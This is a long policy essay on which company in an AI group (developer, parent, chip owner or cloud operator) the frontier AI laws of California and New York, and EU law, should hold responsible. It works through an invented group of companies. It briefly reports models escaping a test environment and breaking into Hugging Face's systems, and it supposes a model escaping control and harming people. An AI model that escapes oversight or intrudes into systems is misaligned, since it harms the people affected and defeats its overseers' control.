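# Who should answer for AI: the developer company, its parent, the compute owner or the controller of the model

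## How an AI business is divided among companies

Laws on advanced artificial intelligence (AI) give companies duties such as publishing a safety plan or reporting a serious accident. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, puts these duties on a "frontier developer", which roughly means whoever trains a very large AI model. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, uses the same term. The European Union's AI Act puts its duties on a "provider". Some proposals would put such duties on the owner of the data center.

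The name most readers would take to be an AI product's developer, such as Google or Anthropic, usually covers several companies linked by shares and contracts. One company trains the model. Another may hold its weights, the numbers that are adjusted in training and determine how the model behaves. The chips may belong to a company with no staff, and the building that houses them to someone else. Deciding who should answer for a model therefore means deciding which of these companies the law should hold responsible.

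### Parents, affiliates and limited liability

A legal entity is a company, trust or other body that the law treats as a person. It can own things, sign contracts, owe duties and be sued in its own name. A parent is a company that holds enough shares or votes in another company, its subsidiary, to direct that company's decisions. Parents often have parents of their own, and the entity at the top of the chain is the ultimate parent. For example, Google DeepMind, the laboratory behind the Gemini models, belongs to Google, and Google belongs to Alphabet, the publicly traded ultimate parent.

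"Affiliate" is a broader term, which the RAISE Act defines as a person "controlling, controlled by, or under common control with" another, directly or through intermediaries. California's definition, which CounselStack reprints, uses the same wording. A parent, its subsidiary and the subsidiary's sister companies are therefore all affiliates of one another. Neither law defines "control". A parent that owns every share of a company clearly controls it, but it is debatable whether a minority shareholder does, such as Microsoft in OpenAI.

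Each entity is responsible for its own debts. When a company cannot pay, its shareholders normally lose only what they invested, whether they are parent companies or individual savers. This rule, called limited liability, is meant to let people invest in businesses they do not run. A small shareholder cannot supervise the directors, and would be unlikely to buy shares if she could lose her home over the company's debts. The rule also lets shares trade at one price, because a share carries the same risk for a rich buyer as for a poor one. Creditors bear the resulting losses, and the usual defence is that they can protect themselves by charging more interest or demanding a guarantee from someone richer.

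That defence applies well to a bank but poorly to a stranger whom the company injures, since the stranger never agreed to lend it anything. A parent company also differs from the retired teacher, because it often runs the subsidiary's business.

### How real groups are arranged

A joint venture is a company or contract through which two or more independent firms run a project together. Meta (2025) announced one with funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital. The venture will develop and own Hyperion, a data center campus in Louisiana with development costs of about $27 billion. Blue Owl's funds hold 80% and Meta holds 20%, but Meta manages the construction and the property and has agreed to lease every facility on the campus. It also guaranteed part of the campus's value for the first 16 years, so it may owe the venture a capped sum if it leaves. Questions about what the machines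 are doing would therefore have to go to Meta, even though Blue Owl's funds own most of the venture.

Fortune (2025) described the Hyperion company as a special-purpose vehicle, a company that exists to hold one asset or project and its debt. The arrangement let Meta build the campus without putting the full $27 billion of debt on its own balance sheet.

Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, rents most of its computing power. It spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, and by the end of June it had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started, according to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*, Global Data Center Hub's (2026) summary of the company's stock market filing.

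Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes how several companies finance and own the chips and data centers that supply Anthropic. Investors committed to lend $34.5 billion to a special-purpose vehicle, which buys Google's AI chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Five separate project companies borrowed about $15.2 billion to build data centers, which they will lease to a cloud firm called Fluidstack, and Anthropic pays Fluidstack. Broadcom, which designs the chips with Google, has promised to cover much of the lenders' loss if Anthropic stops paying. Google has made a similar promise about Fluidstack's rent. Google also competes with Anthropic, and it owns roughly 14% of the company, according to the newsletter Cape Fear Advisors (*Anthropic, the financing before the filing*).

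A unit of the investment firm Apollo, not Anthropic or Broadcom, set up the vehicle, Quartz (2026) reported. Apollo (2026) presented the deal as the start of a platform for financing computing power for several laboratories, including OpenAI. In October, banks announced another vehicle, worth $63 billion, to lease Broadcom equipment to Anthropic, according to EconoTimes' *Banks Announce $63 Billion Financing Arrangement for Anthropic* (2026).

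The business is split among these companies for a commercial reason. Epoch AI explains that a vehicle holding only the lease, the chips and the debt lets lenders see exactly what they are lending against and lets Broadcom cap what it could owe. Creditors can also protect themselves by charging more interest for more risk, which a bystander harmed by a model cannot do. Investors accepted 5.75% on $24 billion of notes backed by Broadcom's promise, while those who lent $4.5 billion without it, and who are last in line for repayment, got 8.5%.

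The company that owns the chips can be a rival of the developer that uses them. xAI, which makes the Grok models, merged with the rocket company SpaceX in February 2026 and now rents computing capacity to Anthropic and Google, as Alderson (2026) describes in *xAI is looking more like a datacentre REIT than a frontier lab*. SpaceX is therefore the parent company of one frontier model developer and rents computing capacity to two others.

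The people who ultimately own or control these entities are called their beneficial owners, even if other names appear on the records. If a woman owns all of company X, X owns all of company Y, and Y holds 30% of an AI developer, she is the beneficial owner of that 30%, although the developer's share register lists Y.

### Four questions inside "who is accountable?"

The question of who is accountable for a model usually runs four others together:

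1. Whose size or activity brings the law into play?
2. Who must carry out the duty?
3. Who pays if nobody carries it out?
4. Whose names must the regulator receive?

A legislature can give a different answer to each, and New York's did.

The RAISE Act applies fully to a company that meets two tests, one for the company alone and one for its whole group. The company itself must have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. To count as a "large" frontier developer, it and its affiliates must together have taken in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), the policy analyst Dean Ball and the law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan prefer laws that apply to firms based on their spending rather than on a model's properties. As an illustration, they offer a clause covering any "individual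 or entity" that spends over $1 billion a year on advanced AI research. The clause counts only that entity's spending, not its affiliates', although elsewhere in the paper they allow for treating closely related entities as a group.

The RAISE Act places duties only on developers, not on a parent, a chip owner or a cloud company as such. Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new model, and must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. A large frontier developer must also write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk.

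Under the Act, New York's attorney general may seek fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, but only from large frontier developers. A developer whose group falls below the revenue threshold must still report incidents, but the fine for failing to report does not apply to it. The fines go to the state, and injured people cannot sue under the Act. A large developer can also still argue that someone else caused the harm. Victims have to rely on ordinary tort law, where limited liability makes it harder to hold the parent company responsible.

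A large frontier developer must file a statement of its owners with the regulator, and the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) gives the thresholds. If the developer or its ultimate parent is privately held, the statement lists everyone who beneficially owns 5% or more of the developer, or did in the past five years. If either is publicly traded, the threshold is 50%. A developer that fails to file, or that leaves false information uncorrected, risks a penalty of $1,000 a day. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that registration has opened, with a deadline of January 1.

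The law can apply because of a group's revenue, but a single subsidiary must comply with it and pay any fine. The owners on file may be investors who have no contact with the engineers, and being listed does not make them liable.

### An invented group: P, D, W, V, C and S

Real groups are large and keep changing. The six companies below are invented, though each resembles something that exists.

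| Company | Tie to the group | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| P | Ultimate parent | Sets the budget and appoints the directors of D and W |
| D | Subsidiary; P owns all of it | Employs the researchers and trains the models |
| W | Subsidiary; P owns all of it | Holds the weights and the patents, and licenses them to D |
| V | Joint venture; P owns half, an outside investor half | Owns the chips and owes the debt that paid for them |
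| C | Independent cloud firm, under contract | Runs V's chips in its own data center |
| S | Independent distributor, under contract | Sells access to the models abroad |

Suppose five companies, D, V, C, W and S, divide an AI business. D trains a model on V's chips, which C keeps running. The model's finished weights go to W. When a customer of S types a request, the model answers it on machines that C operates.

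Suppose the model took more than 10^26 operations to train and part of it runs in New York, as the RAISE Act requires. D is then a frontier developer. Whether it is a large one depends on which companies receive the revenue. If customers abroad pay S $600 million in a year, S keeps $150 million and passes $450 million to W, and P and D earn another $40 million from outsiders, the group's revenue is $490 million and D is not large. If P bought S, the same sales would bring the group's revenue to $640 million, and D would be large. V's revenue might also count, depending on whether owning half the shares amounts to control.

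Suppose D is a large developer, and the model escapes its operators' control while serving one of S's customers and someone is hurt. That is a critical safety incident under the Act. C's engineers, who watch the machines, notice it first, but the Act does not require C to report anything or to tell D. D has 72 hours to report, starting only when it determines that an incident has happened or learns enough to have reasonable grounds to believe one has. If D first learns of the incident from C three weeks later, it can still report on time.

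If D learns of the incident and files nothing, the attorney general can pursue D. But D may own little beyond its laptops and its licence, since W holds the weights and V holds the chips. Lawyers call a company judgment-proof when it is too poor to pay what a court may order. D could probably pay a $1 million fine if P keeps it funded, but a claim for a thousand deaths would strain its ability to pay.

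The Act could be read more widely. Its definition of a "person" includes joint ventures and any "group of persons acting in concert", so a court might treat P, D and W as a single frontier developer. The daily penalty for a missing ownership statement applies to "any person" who develops, deploys or operates a "large frontier model". The Act does not define that phrase, and C arguably operates such a model. No court has ruled on either point because the Act is not yet in force. As for W, the developer must renew its statement whenever ownership of the model changes, but the statement need not name the holder of the weights or the owner of the chips unless the office adds them to its form.

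If the model does harm, or the report never arrives, which of these companies should answer for it? D trained the model and employs the people who understand it. P set D's budget and has the money. V owns the chips the model depended on. W formally holds the weights, but D's engineers can alter them and C's engineers can switch off the machines.

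## The case for the company that develops the model

The frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois make the developer answerable by putting their duties on the "person" who trained, or began to train, a very large model. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would also have put duties on auditors and on firms that supply computing power.

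Ball and Ramakrishnan make the fullest argument for holding the developer responsible. They argue mainly against laws that apply to models with certain properties and laws that apply to particular uses of AI. They propose a law that is triggered by a company's spending and covers its conduct as a whole.

### Why the size of a training run is a poor trigger

SB 1047 would have applied to models that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train and, after an amendment, more than $100 million of computing power. Nobody had found that models above that threshold are especially likely to cause a catastrophe. Most of the bill's supporters defended it as a rough proxy that would cover the generation of models after GPT-4. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that the law often uses proxies, such as a minimum driving age, but they object that this one was already becoming outdated.

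In September 2024, the month of the veto, OpenAI released o1. The company had used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, to train it to work through a problem before replying. It did much better than any other frontier model in mathematics and coding. A far smaller version, o1-mini, also beat many frontier models in those subjects, though it almost certainly took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Both models also do better when given more computing power to answer, which a count of training operations doesn't include. The same weights can therefore be more or less capable depending on how long the operator lets them run.

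Figures that Anthropic released in December 2026 support part of this. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that three successive Claude Sonnet models, 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, were almost equally good at predicting text after pretraining, the long first stage of training, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was ahead of o3 after pretraining but scored 137 to o3's 149. The test set-ups differed, so the scores are only roughly comparable. The figures are also evidence against measures that count only the compute used in pretraining, whereas SB 53 counts reinforcement learning as well.

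Counting is harder than it sounds. When legislators first proposed compute thresholds, pretraining took about 99% of a model's training budget. By mid-2025 observers put the later stages at 10 to 20%, and rising. Ball and Ramakrishnan list questions that a statute would have to settle:

- Does the computing power that generated artificial training data count?
- If a run crashes and restarts from a saved copy, do the repeated operations count twice?
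- If a model keeps learning after release, does running it count as training it?
- If a model above the line discovers a better design, and the developer uses that design to train a model below the line, does the second model fall under the law?

Each question has several reasonable answers, so two states with the same threshold in their statutes could disagree about whether the same model exceeds it. Developers would have a reason to stay just under the threshold, and regulators who suspected this would have to audit training records, which would cost money without directly improving safety.

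A legislature could write a law for any model with a dangerous property, such as a settled tendency to deceive, rather than rely on a proxy. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that researchers do not yet agree on how to measure such properties, which are likely to emerge during training, when they are hardest to assess. Worse, developers would have a reason not to look for dangerous properties, because finding one would bring them under the law. This matters a good deal while the public learns most of what it knows about these models from the developers' own tests.

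Rules about use have a different weakness. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill that would have required risk plans and impact assessments from businesses whose AI systems affect access to jobs, credit or insurance. It defined "decision" so broadly that a small firm advertising a job on social media might have had to write an assessment, because the site's algorithm decides who sees the ad. And if a model develops a tendency to deceive during training, its users can hardly detect or correct it, since they may be the people it deceives.

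### Risks that belong to the firm

Some dangers come from how a developer is run rather than from any property of its models. A foreign government could steal a powerful training method that the developer guarded badly and use it to build its own models. An unvetted employee could sabotage the systems the developer relies on for safety, or the developer could quietly abolish the internal body meant to prevent such things. Any of this could happen while the developer's models passed every test.

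Other dangers arise from how a firm uses and combines its models. One of Ball and Ramakrishnan's examples is a developer that uses a powerful model in-house to make money on the financial markets, where the risk also depends on the firm's trading strategies, staff and other software. In another, a firm has a highly capable agent that lacks dangerous biological knowledge and a much weaker model that has it. Neither is very worrying alone, but letting them work together might create a problem that separate assessments would not reveal. Hundreds of small models working in parallel could create the same kind of problem, even if each is well under any threshold.

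Ball and Ramakrishnan compare how American regulators treat drugs and banks. Drugs are regulated product by product. Development is slow, and the manufacturer can seldom make a pill more dangerous once it has left the factory. A bank's services are continuous, and a failure in its processes can turn a safe product into a risky one overnight. Regulators therefore supervise many financial firms as institutions, with different rules for firms of different sizes. A widely used AI system is more like the bank's product. Its safety depends on the developer continuing to watch for jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its safeguards) and for hidden instructions on the web pages that its agents read.

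The comparison fits a model that its developer runs as a service. It fits less well when a developer publishes the weights for anyone to download, because the developer can no longer monitor or withdraw the downloaded copies and has little influence over them. In that respect, the copies are more like pills.

The sample $1 billion trigger covers actual spending in the previous calendar year or planned spending in the current one. Ball and Ramakrishnan do not insist on the figure, and they suggest that a legislature might count only spending on computing power. They mainly argue that the list of companies spending such sums changes more slowly than the models do, and that generalist legislators can follow it more easily. A high threshold would also spare start-ups and let the government's few technical experts concentrate on the firms that matter most. A proposed ballot measure, the *California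 AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, has a longer list of company-level tests, including more than $500 million a year in AI research spending, a valuation above $10 billion and more than 500 employees working on AI.

Spending can also be hard to measure. A developer may rent chips to train models one month and serve customers the next, and someone must decide how much of the rent to count as research. Accountants routinely make such allocations and outside auditors check them, but no comparable profession yet counts training operations.

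An entity trigger would also change what developers must report. A law built around models must define a "new" model, which is awkward when developers constantly adjust, combine and extend old ones. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest instead that developers report at regular intervals on any major new capability or dangerous tendency they find in anything they are training, storing or running. Between reports, they would disclose any major decision likely to raise capabilities or risk, whatever they called it.

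### How the laws in force mix the two

Ball and Ramakrishnan also describe a design they call a sensible intermediate step. In this design, one model above 10^26 operations brings a developer under the law, and the duties then extend to all the developer's risky activities. The state laws resemble it, but most of their duties still depend on particular models.

California's law, as reprinted by CounselStack, defines a frontier model as a foundation model (a general-purpose model trained on broad data) that took more than 10^26 operations to train. A frontier developer is a "person who has trained, or initiated the training of" such a model, so someone who starts a training run intending to pass that threshold is a frontier developer from the start. As in New York, the heavier duties fall only on large frontier developers. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups both laws with Illinois's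 SB 315 as laws about transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

The legislature narrowed SB 53 before passing it. According to a California State Assembly analysis, amendments excluded foundation models below the compute threshold and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. They also removed the attorney general's power to change by regulation which developers the law covers. The state's Department of Technology now reviews the definitions every year but can only recommend changes, so updating them takes another act of the legislature.

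Under SB 53, the total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier foundation model. Suppose a developer uses 6 × 10^25 operations for pretraining, 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning and, six months later, another 2 × 10^25 for an upgrade. The first release, at 9 × 10^25, is not a frontier model, but the upgrade, at 11 × 10^25, is. If the developer had trained two separate models from scratch at 9 × 10^25 each, neither would be a frontier model. The definition does not mention artificial data or crashed runs, and the total excludes operations used to run the model for customers.

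In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Until then it was easy to assume that every leading model was well over that line. The disclosure came in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), a reply to a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist that laboratories should pace themselves by how well their models predict text. The figure includes the later stages of training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong.

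This does not exempt Anthropic from the law. A company needs only one frontier model to be a frontier developer, and "most" leaves room for some models above 10^26. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, pointed out that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more. A company that kept all its models below 10^26 would not be a frontier developer, whatever its revenue.

The disclosure matters more for the individual duties. SB 53, like New York's law, requires a transparency report when a developer deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model, according to a summary in the National Law Review. A Claude model at 7 × 10^25 operations is not a frontier model, so SB 53 requires no report on it. The definitions of "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incident" also refer to frontier models. If this smaller model escaped its operators' control and killed someone,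 Anthropic would have no duty under SB 53 to report the death, even though it is a frontier developer.

SB 53 also covers firm-level risks unevenly. Its definition of "catastrophic risk" includes risk from a developer's storage and internal use of a frontier model, so a large developer's safety framework has to address stolen weights and in-house agents, but it does not have to address stolen training methods. A model used only internally never triggers a transparency report, because the statute defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party.

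Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish concluded from the same figures that regulators' reliance on the 10^26 line had left one recent incident outside the rules, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). In that incident, models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported the state's position that the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold.

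Compute may not be the whole explanation. Most of SB 53's categories of critical safety incident require death, bodily injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to elicit the deception. A break-in that hurt nobody could fall outside all of these categories, however large the model was. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California in August to strengthen it, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

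Since June, Anthropic has recommended lowering the threshold to 10^25 operations for models from large developers. The European Union's AI Act already presumes that general-purpose models above that threshold pose systemic risk. McCandlish expects the change to cover more Claude models, and perhaps to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals, because the company thinks it trains more efficiently than they do. Since the lower threshold would apply only to large developers, coverage would depend on a company's size as well as its models. The threshold would still become outdated as algorithms improve, and McCandlish expects that progress to speed up as AI does more of the research.

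Ball and Ramakrishnan warned in 2025 that compute thresholds were already missing capable models, and that more efficient training could make the thresholds even less reliable. They also thought the most powerful models of the next few years would probably pass any threshold then under consideration, which would ease that problem but eventually bring too many companies under the law. Seventeen months later, most of the year's models from one of the leading laboratories were below the threshold. So far, their warning about missed models has been more accurate than their forecast.

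### Whom the newer proposals would cover

The 2026 proposals for new federal rules differ on who should answer for AI. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) places duties on developers that grow with the hazard level of their models. Federal agencies and the national laboratories would write a hazard scale for AI, similar to the Department of Energy's grading of nuclear facilities, and each higher level would require stricter safeguards. Independent examiners would work inside the companies, as in federal oversight of large financial institutions and nuclear plants.

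Ball and Ramakrishnan's worry about developers that would rather not know about risks applies to this design. The framework partly addresses it by placing examiners on site and threatening consequences for companies that hide known risks. But those consequences wouldn't cover risks that nobody has looked for, so much would depend on what the examiners could test themselves.

OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* assigns duties to more companies. On cybersecurity, OpenAI wants governments to require four groups to secure the systems they control: frontier developers, the services that host and run models, the organizations that offer models to end users, and the users themselves. In the invented group, that would include D, C, S and S's customers. It would not include V, which neither runs models nor offers them to the public. OpenAI's more general proposals on transparency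 and accountability are about frontier laboratories.

The two documents differ partly because they address different dangers. Hackers can enter through any weak point, so it makes sense to ask everyone who runs a system to secure it, but only the developer can study how a model behaves during training.

### Why stop at D?

Ball and Ramakrishnan show why a law should look at the firm and not just the model. They do not show that the firm must be only the legal entity that trains the model, and that claim requires further arguments.

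One argument for holding the developer responsible is that people should be able to tell in advance whether a law applies to them. SB 53 builds this into the yearly review of its definitions. The criteria, which the California Department of Technology reproduces under *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, favour definitions that are simple to use, that outsiders can verify, and that let a person know before training begins whether the law will apply. The developer is the easiest company to identify by this standard, because it knows that it is starting a training run and how large it plans to make it. Its parent's other subsidiaries may not know. The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* praises the 10^26 and $500 million thresholds for their clear and narrow scope.

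That clarity helps D more than it helps the public. Laboratories usually keep their operation counts secret from competitors, and Anthropic says outside estimates of its counts were typically too high. So the present trigger gives reasonably good advance notice but is hard for outsiders to verify. Audited spending would probably be easier to verify.

Another argument is that a duty works best when one board of directors has to answer for it. D's directors can hire the security staff and stop a training run. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention that a law might require a chief risk officer who reports directly to the board, and such a rule has to specify whose board. If P, D, W and C all had to report the same accident, each might wait for the others to do it, and the regulator could end up with four partial accounts. The argument is weaker because P appoints D's directors, so a board with the formal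 power to stop a training run may not be able to do so against the wishes of the shareholder that pays for it.

Finally, the law has good reasons for normally treating companies as separate. The outside investor in V put money into chips, but it did not choose the training data and has no staff who could assess a model. If owning half of V made it responsible for the model's behaviour, it would charge more to finance the next data center or refuse to finance it. The same reasoning supports some protection for P if it actually leaves D alone, but much less if P decides what D trains and when D releases it.

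### Split spending and small laboratories

A developer could avoid a $1 billion trigger by setting up several companies and splitting its research budget among them so that none reaches the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan raise this objection and answer it briefly. Courts and regulators already have ways of looking past such arrangements in other fields, such as veil piercing, in which a court makes owners answer for their company's debts. Very few firms can credibly claim to be at the frontier, so it would be obvious if one of them tried to hide.

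The reply is plausible for a crude scheme. If a famous laboratory became four laboratories with $400 million each, journalists would notice within days. But AI groups already set up separate companies for financial reasons, as with Anthropic's chip-leasing vehicle, and a split that lowers the developer's counted spending may look like ordinary business. The sample clause also lacks a rule for adding up the spending of related companies, so a legislature would have to write one.

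Ball and Ramakrishnan are more troubled by another objection, that dangerous abilities might spread, so that models well behind the frontier could help people make biological weapons. A law aimed at the biggest spenders would miss the firms that made those models. SB 53's findings include a similar warning that models from smaller companies may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that more legislation may then be necessary (Emerging Technology Observatory's copy, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

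Ball and Ramakrishnan concede most of this. They think regulation of the largest developers would still be necessary in such a world, because the most advanced systems would bring dangers of their own, but it might not be enough. A second law for smaller firms could work if their number were manageable, but Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt it would stay that way. They also think strict limits on who may own or use powerful models would threaten personal liberty and would probably fail without international agreement. Their firmest suggestion is heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure, partly with frontier models. They say they have no very good answer for how to regulate everything behind the frontier.

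Anthropic's figures make the concession more pressing. If a leading company can advance the frontier with fewer than 10^26 operations, smaller companies that learn its methods may be able to follow. Forum readers disagreed about how soon. BackslashN feared that computing clusters too small for anyone to monitor might already be dangerous. Nesov guessed that matching Fable 5 with the newest methods would still take about 10^26 operations. This rough estimate from outside the company is almost exactly the legal threshold.

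California may stop using size to decide which AI developers to regulate. In November 2026, a report prepared for the governor with expert advice recommended baseline standards for every AI company, independent testing and the power to order an emergency shutdown, according to the governor's announcement, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The standards would also cover small developers, but they would create the problem Ball and Ramakrishnan warn about, because the state's few experts would have many more companies to watch.

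### The rule applied to the invented group

Suppose D plans a run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations and carries it out alone. D is a frontier developer from the day the run starts. It must publish the transparency report, and it must report incidents even if V's chips failed or C's engineers made the mistake. V, C and S have no duties as developers. On the most natural reading, that remains true of S even if it obtains a copy of the model and removes the safeguards with a short round of fine-tuning, because California's definition depends on how much computing power "the person has used" or intends to use, and S would have used very little.

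Suppose D does 8 × 10^25 operations of pretraining and hands the model to W, whose own staff add 4 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning. The finished model took 1.2 × 10^26 operations and looks like a frontier model. But neither D nor W used that much alone, so their lawyers could argue that the model has no frontier developer. That argument would be harder to make in New York, where a "person" can be a group acting in concert.

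The $1 billion trigger can produce the same result. If D spends $900 million a year on research and W spends $300 million, the sample clause covers neither, although P approved both budgets and knows they total $1.2 billion.

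## The case for the ultimate parent and its whole group

A rule that applied to the whole group would catch both arrangements, because it would add D's and W's figures together. The main reason for holding the ultimate parent responsible is that it controls the budget, the profits and the choice of directors, so it can make a subsidiary's legal duty ineffective.

Suppose the law requires D to keep a safety team and to hold back each model until the team has tested it. D's directors mean to comply, but P can replace them, cut the team's budget or move the team's best people to W. P can also have D transfer an untested model to a new subsidiary whose directors never promised to test it. D may then have broken no rule, because it no longer has the model.

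P can move money just as easily. It can take D's profits as dividends every year and rent chips to D instead of giving it any, which leaves D with little for a court to take. P keeps the gains from a risky release and at worst loses what it left in D. If P had to pay from its own funds, its directors would have more reason to ask whether the model was ready.

The argument applies best to groups like Alphabet, where the laboratory relies on the rest of the group for money and customers. It adds little for a laboratory at the top of its own group, where the developer and the ultimate parent are the same company.

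### How the American laws count the group

California and New York use the group mainly to measure size. Both define a large frontier developer as a frontier developer that "together with its affiliates collectively" had more than $500 million in annual gross revenues in the preceding calendar year.

The laws add up the group's revenue but not its computing power, so P's revenue can make D a large frontier developer only if D is already a frontier developer.

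The definition of "affiliate", which CounselStack reprints, includes control through intermediaries, so P cannot avoid being D's affiliate by putting a holding company between them.

"Annual gross revenues" include revenue from outside AI and outside the state. If P owned a supermarket chain, the chain's sales would count. Counting them makes sense when a laboratory's work goes into its sister companies' products, since the laboratory may sell almost nothing itself. Without the affiliates clause, some laboratories with very rich owners would get the lighter rules meant for start-ups.

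The laws do not specify whether sales inside the group count. In the earlier example, P, D and W took in $490 million from outsiders. If D also paid W $20 million for its licence, adding up the three companies' separate revenues would give $510 million, and D would count as large. Consolidated accounts, which cancel out sales between members of a group, would still show $490 million. The consolidated figure is more sensible, because payments between members bring no new money into the group.

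Under the phrase "in the preceding calendar year", the revenue counted is last year's, but the affiliates are apparently this year's. If a company that earned $3 billion last year buys D in March, D probably becomes large as soon as the sale closes. If the company later sells D to a small firm, D probably stops being large when that sale closes.

Even after all this adding up, the duties fall on D. New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the bill that gave the RAISE Act its present form, also requires the large developer to pay a share of the regulator's running costs and name three contacts for official inquiries, none of whom has to work for the parent. The developer's safety framework must describe how it reviews its risk assessments "as part of the decision to deploy" a model. If P makes that decision and overrules the review, the attorney general can fine D for departing from its framework,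 but P has broken no rule that applies to it.

Sister companies create another gap. A developer owes a transparency report only when it makes a model available to a third party, and neither law specifies whether an affiliate is one. If W is a third party, D must publish a report by the time it gives W a new frontier model. If W is not, P's whole group could use the model without any public report, and a large developer would only have to send the state confidential summaries of its risk assessments.

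SB 53 also forbids frontier developers from retaliating against employees who report catastrophic risks, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. An employee of P who learned that P had overruled D's safety team might have no protection, because they would work for P rather than D.

### How the threshold reached $500 million

When the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection took up SB 53 in July 2025, the bill applied to anyone who had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, regardless of revenue. The committee added a threshold of $100 million in annual revenue "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups", according to its staff's analysis for the hearing, *SB 53* (2025).

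The rise to $500 million by September was one of several changes made to "address opposition concerns", according to a later analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Legislators also dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, still opposed the bill, while Anthropic supported it.

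New York's original RAISE Act covered developers that spent more than $5 million on computing power for a single frontier model and more than $100 million in total, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The 2026 amendment replaced this spending test with California's revenue test. It also reduced the maximum fines to a tenth of their former level, so that a first violation now costs at most $1 million instead of $10 million, and a later one $3 million instead of $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

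The two tests cover different companies. A start-up that has raised $4 billion from investors, spent half of it on training and sold nothing would have been a large developer under New York's first version. Under the present version it is one only if its affiliates bring in enough revenue, so the switch made the affiliates clause much more important.

### One undertaking, several companies

European competition law also makes the parent pay. Its prohibitions apply to "undertakings", which the EU treaties do not define. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, uses the word for an economic unit that does business, even if the unit consists of several legal entities. A subsidiary belongs to its parent's undertaking if the parent exercises decisive influence over it, meaning that the subsidiary mostly follows the parent's instructions instead of deciding its conduct on the market independently.

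The leading case is *Akzo Nobel* (2009). Subsidiaries of the Dutch chemicals group had joined a cartel in choline chloride, an additive for animal feed. The European Commission imposed a €20.99 million fine and held the ultimate parent jointly liable, without having to show that the parent itself took part in the cartel. The Court upheld the decision. When a parent owns all of a subsidiary's shares, the Commission may presume that the parent exercises decisive influence over it. The parent then has to prove otherwise, and parents very rarely succeed.

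The doctrine makes another company liable for the fine and also raises the maximum, which is 10% of the whole undertaking's turnover (revenue). The Commission has used it against an AI developer's parent, though not over AI. When it fined Google €2.42 billion in 2017 for favouring its own shopping service, it held Alphabet, Google's parent since 2015, jointly liable for about €524 million. American law presumes the opposite. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the Supreme Court held that a parent is not liable for a subsidiary's pollution merely because it controls the subsidiary.

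The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, adopts part of the doctrine. It caps fines for the most serious violations at €20 million or, for an undertaking, 4% of worldwide turnover if that is higher, and its preamble refers to competition law for the meaning of "undertaking". In 2025 the Court of Justice applied these rules to ILVA, a Danish furniture chain owned by a larger retail group. Prosecutors had sought a fine of 1.5 million kroner because ILVA kept data on former customers for too long, and a Danish court had imposed 100,000. The Court of Justice held that the group's turnover determines the maximum fine, and that judges should also consider the undertaking's real economic capacity when setting the amount.

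A parent's size can raise a GDPR fine that its subsidiary has to pay, but this does not make the parent liable for the fine. In *Deutsche Wohnen* (2023) the Court explained that the competition-law meaning of "undertaking" matters only for calculating such fines.

### Whose turnover the AI Act counts

The AI Act's two main articles on fines use different wording. Article 99, which the Future of Life Institute's *Chapter XII* reprints, covers AI systems. For most breaches, the maximum fine is €15 million or, for an "undertaking", 3% of its worldwide turnover if that is more. For banned practices, the limits are €35 million and 7%.

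The European Commission's *Article 101* (2026) allows providers of general-purpose models, including frontier developers, to be fined up to 3% of "their annual total worldwide turnover" or €15 million, whichever is higher. "Their" refers to the providers, and the article does not use the word "undertaking". The Act defines a provider as a natural or legal person, public authority, agency or other body.

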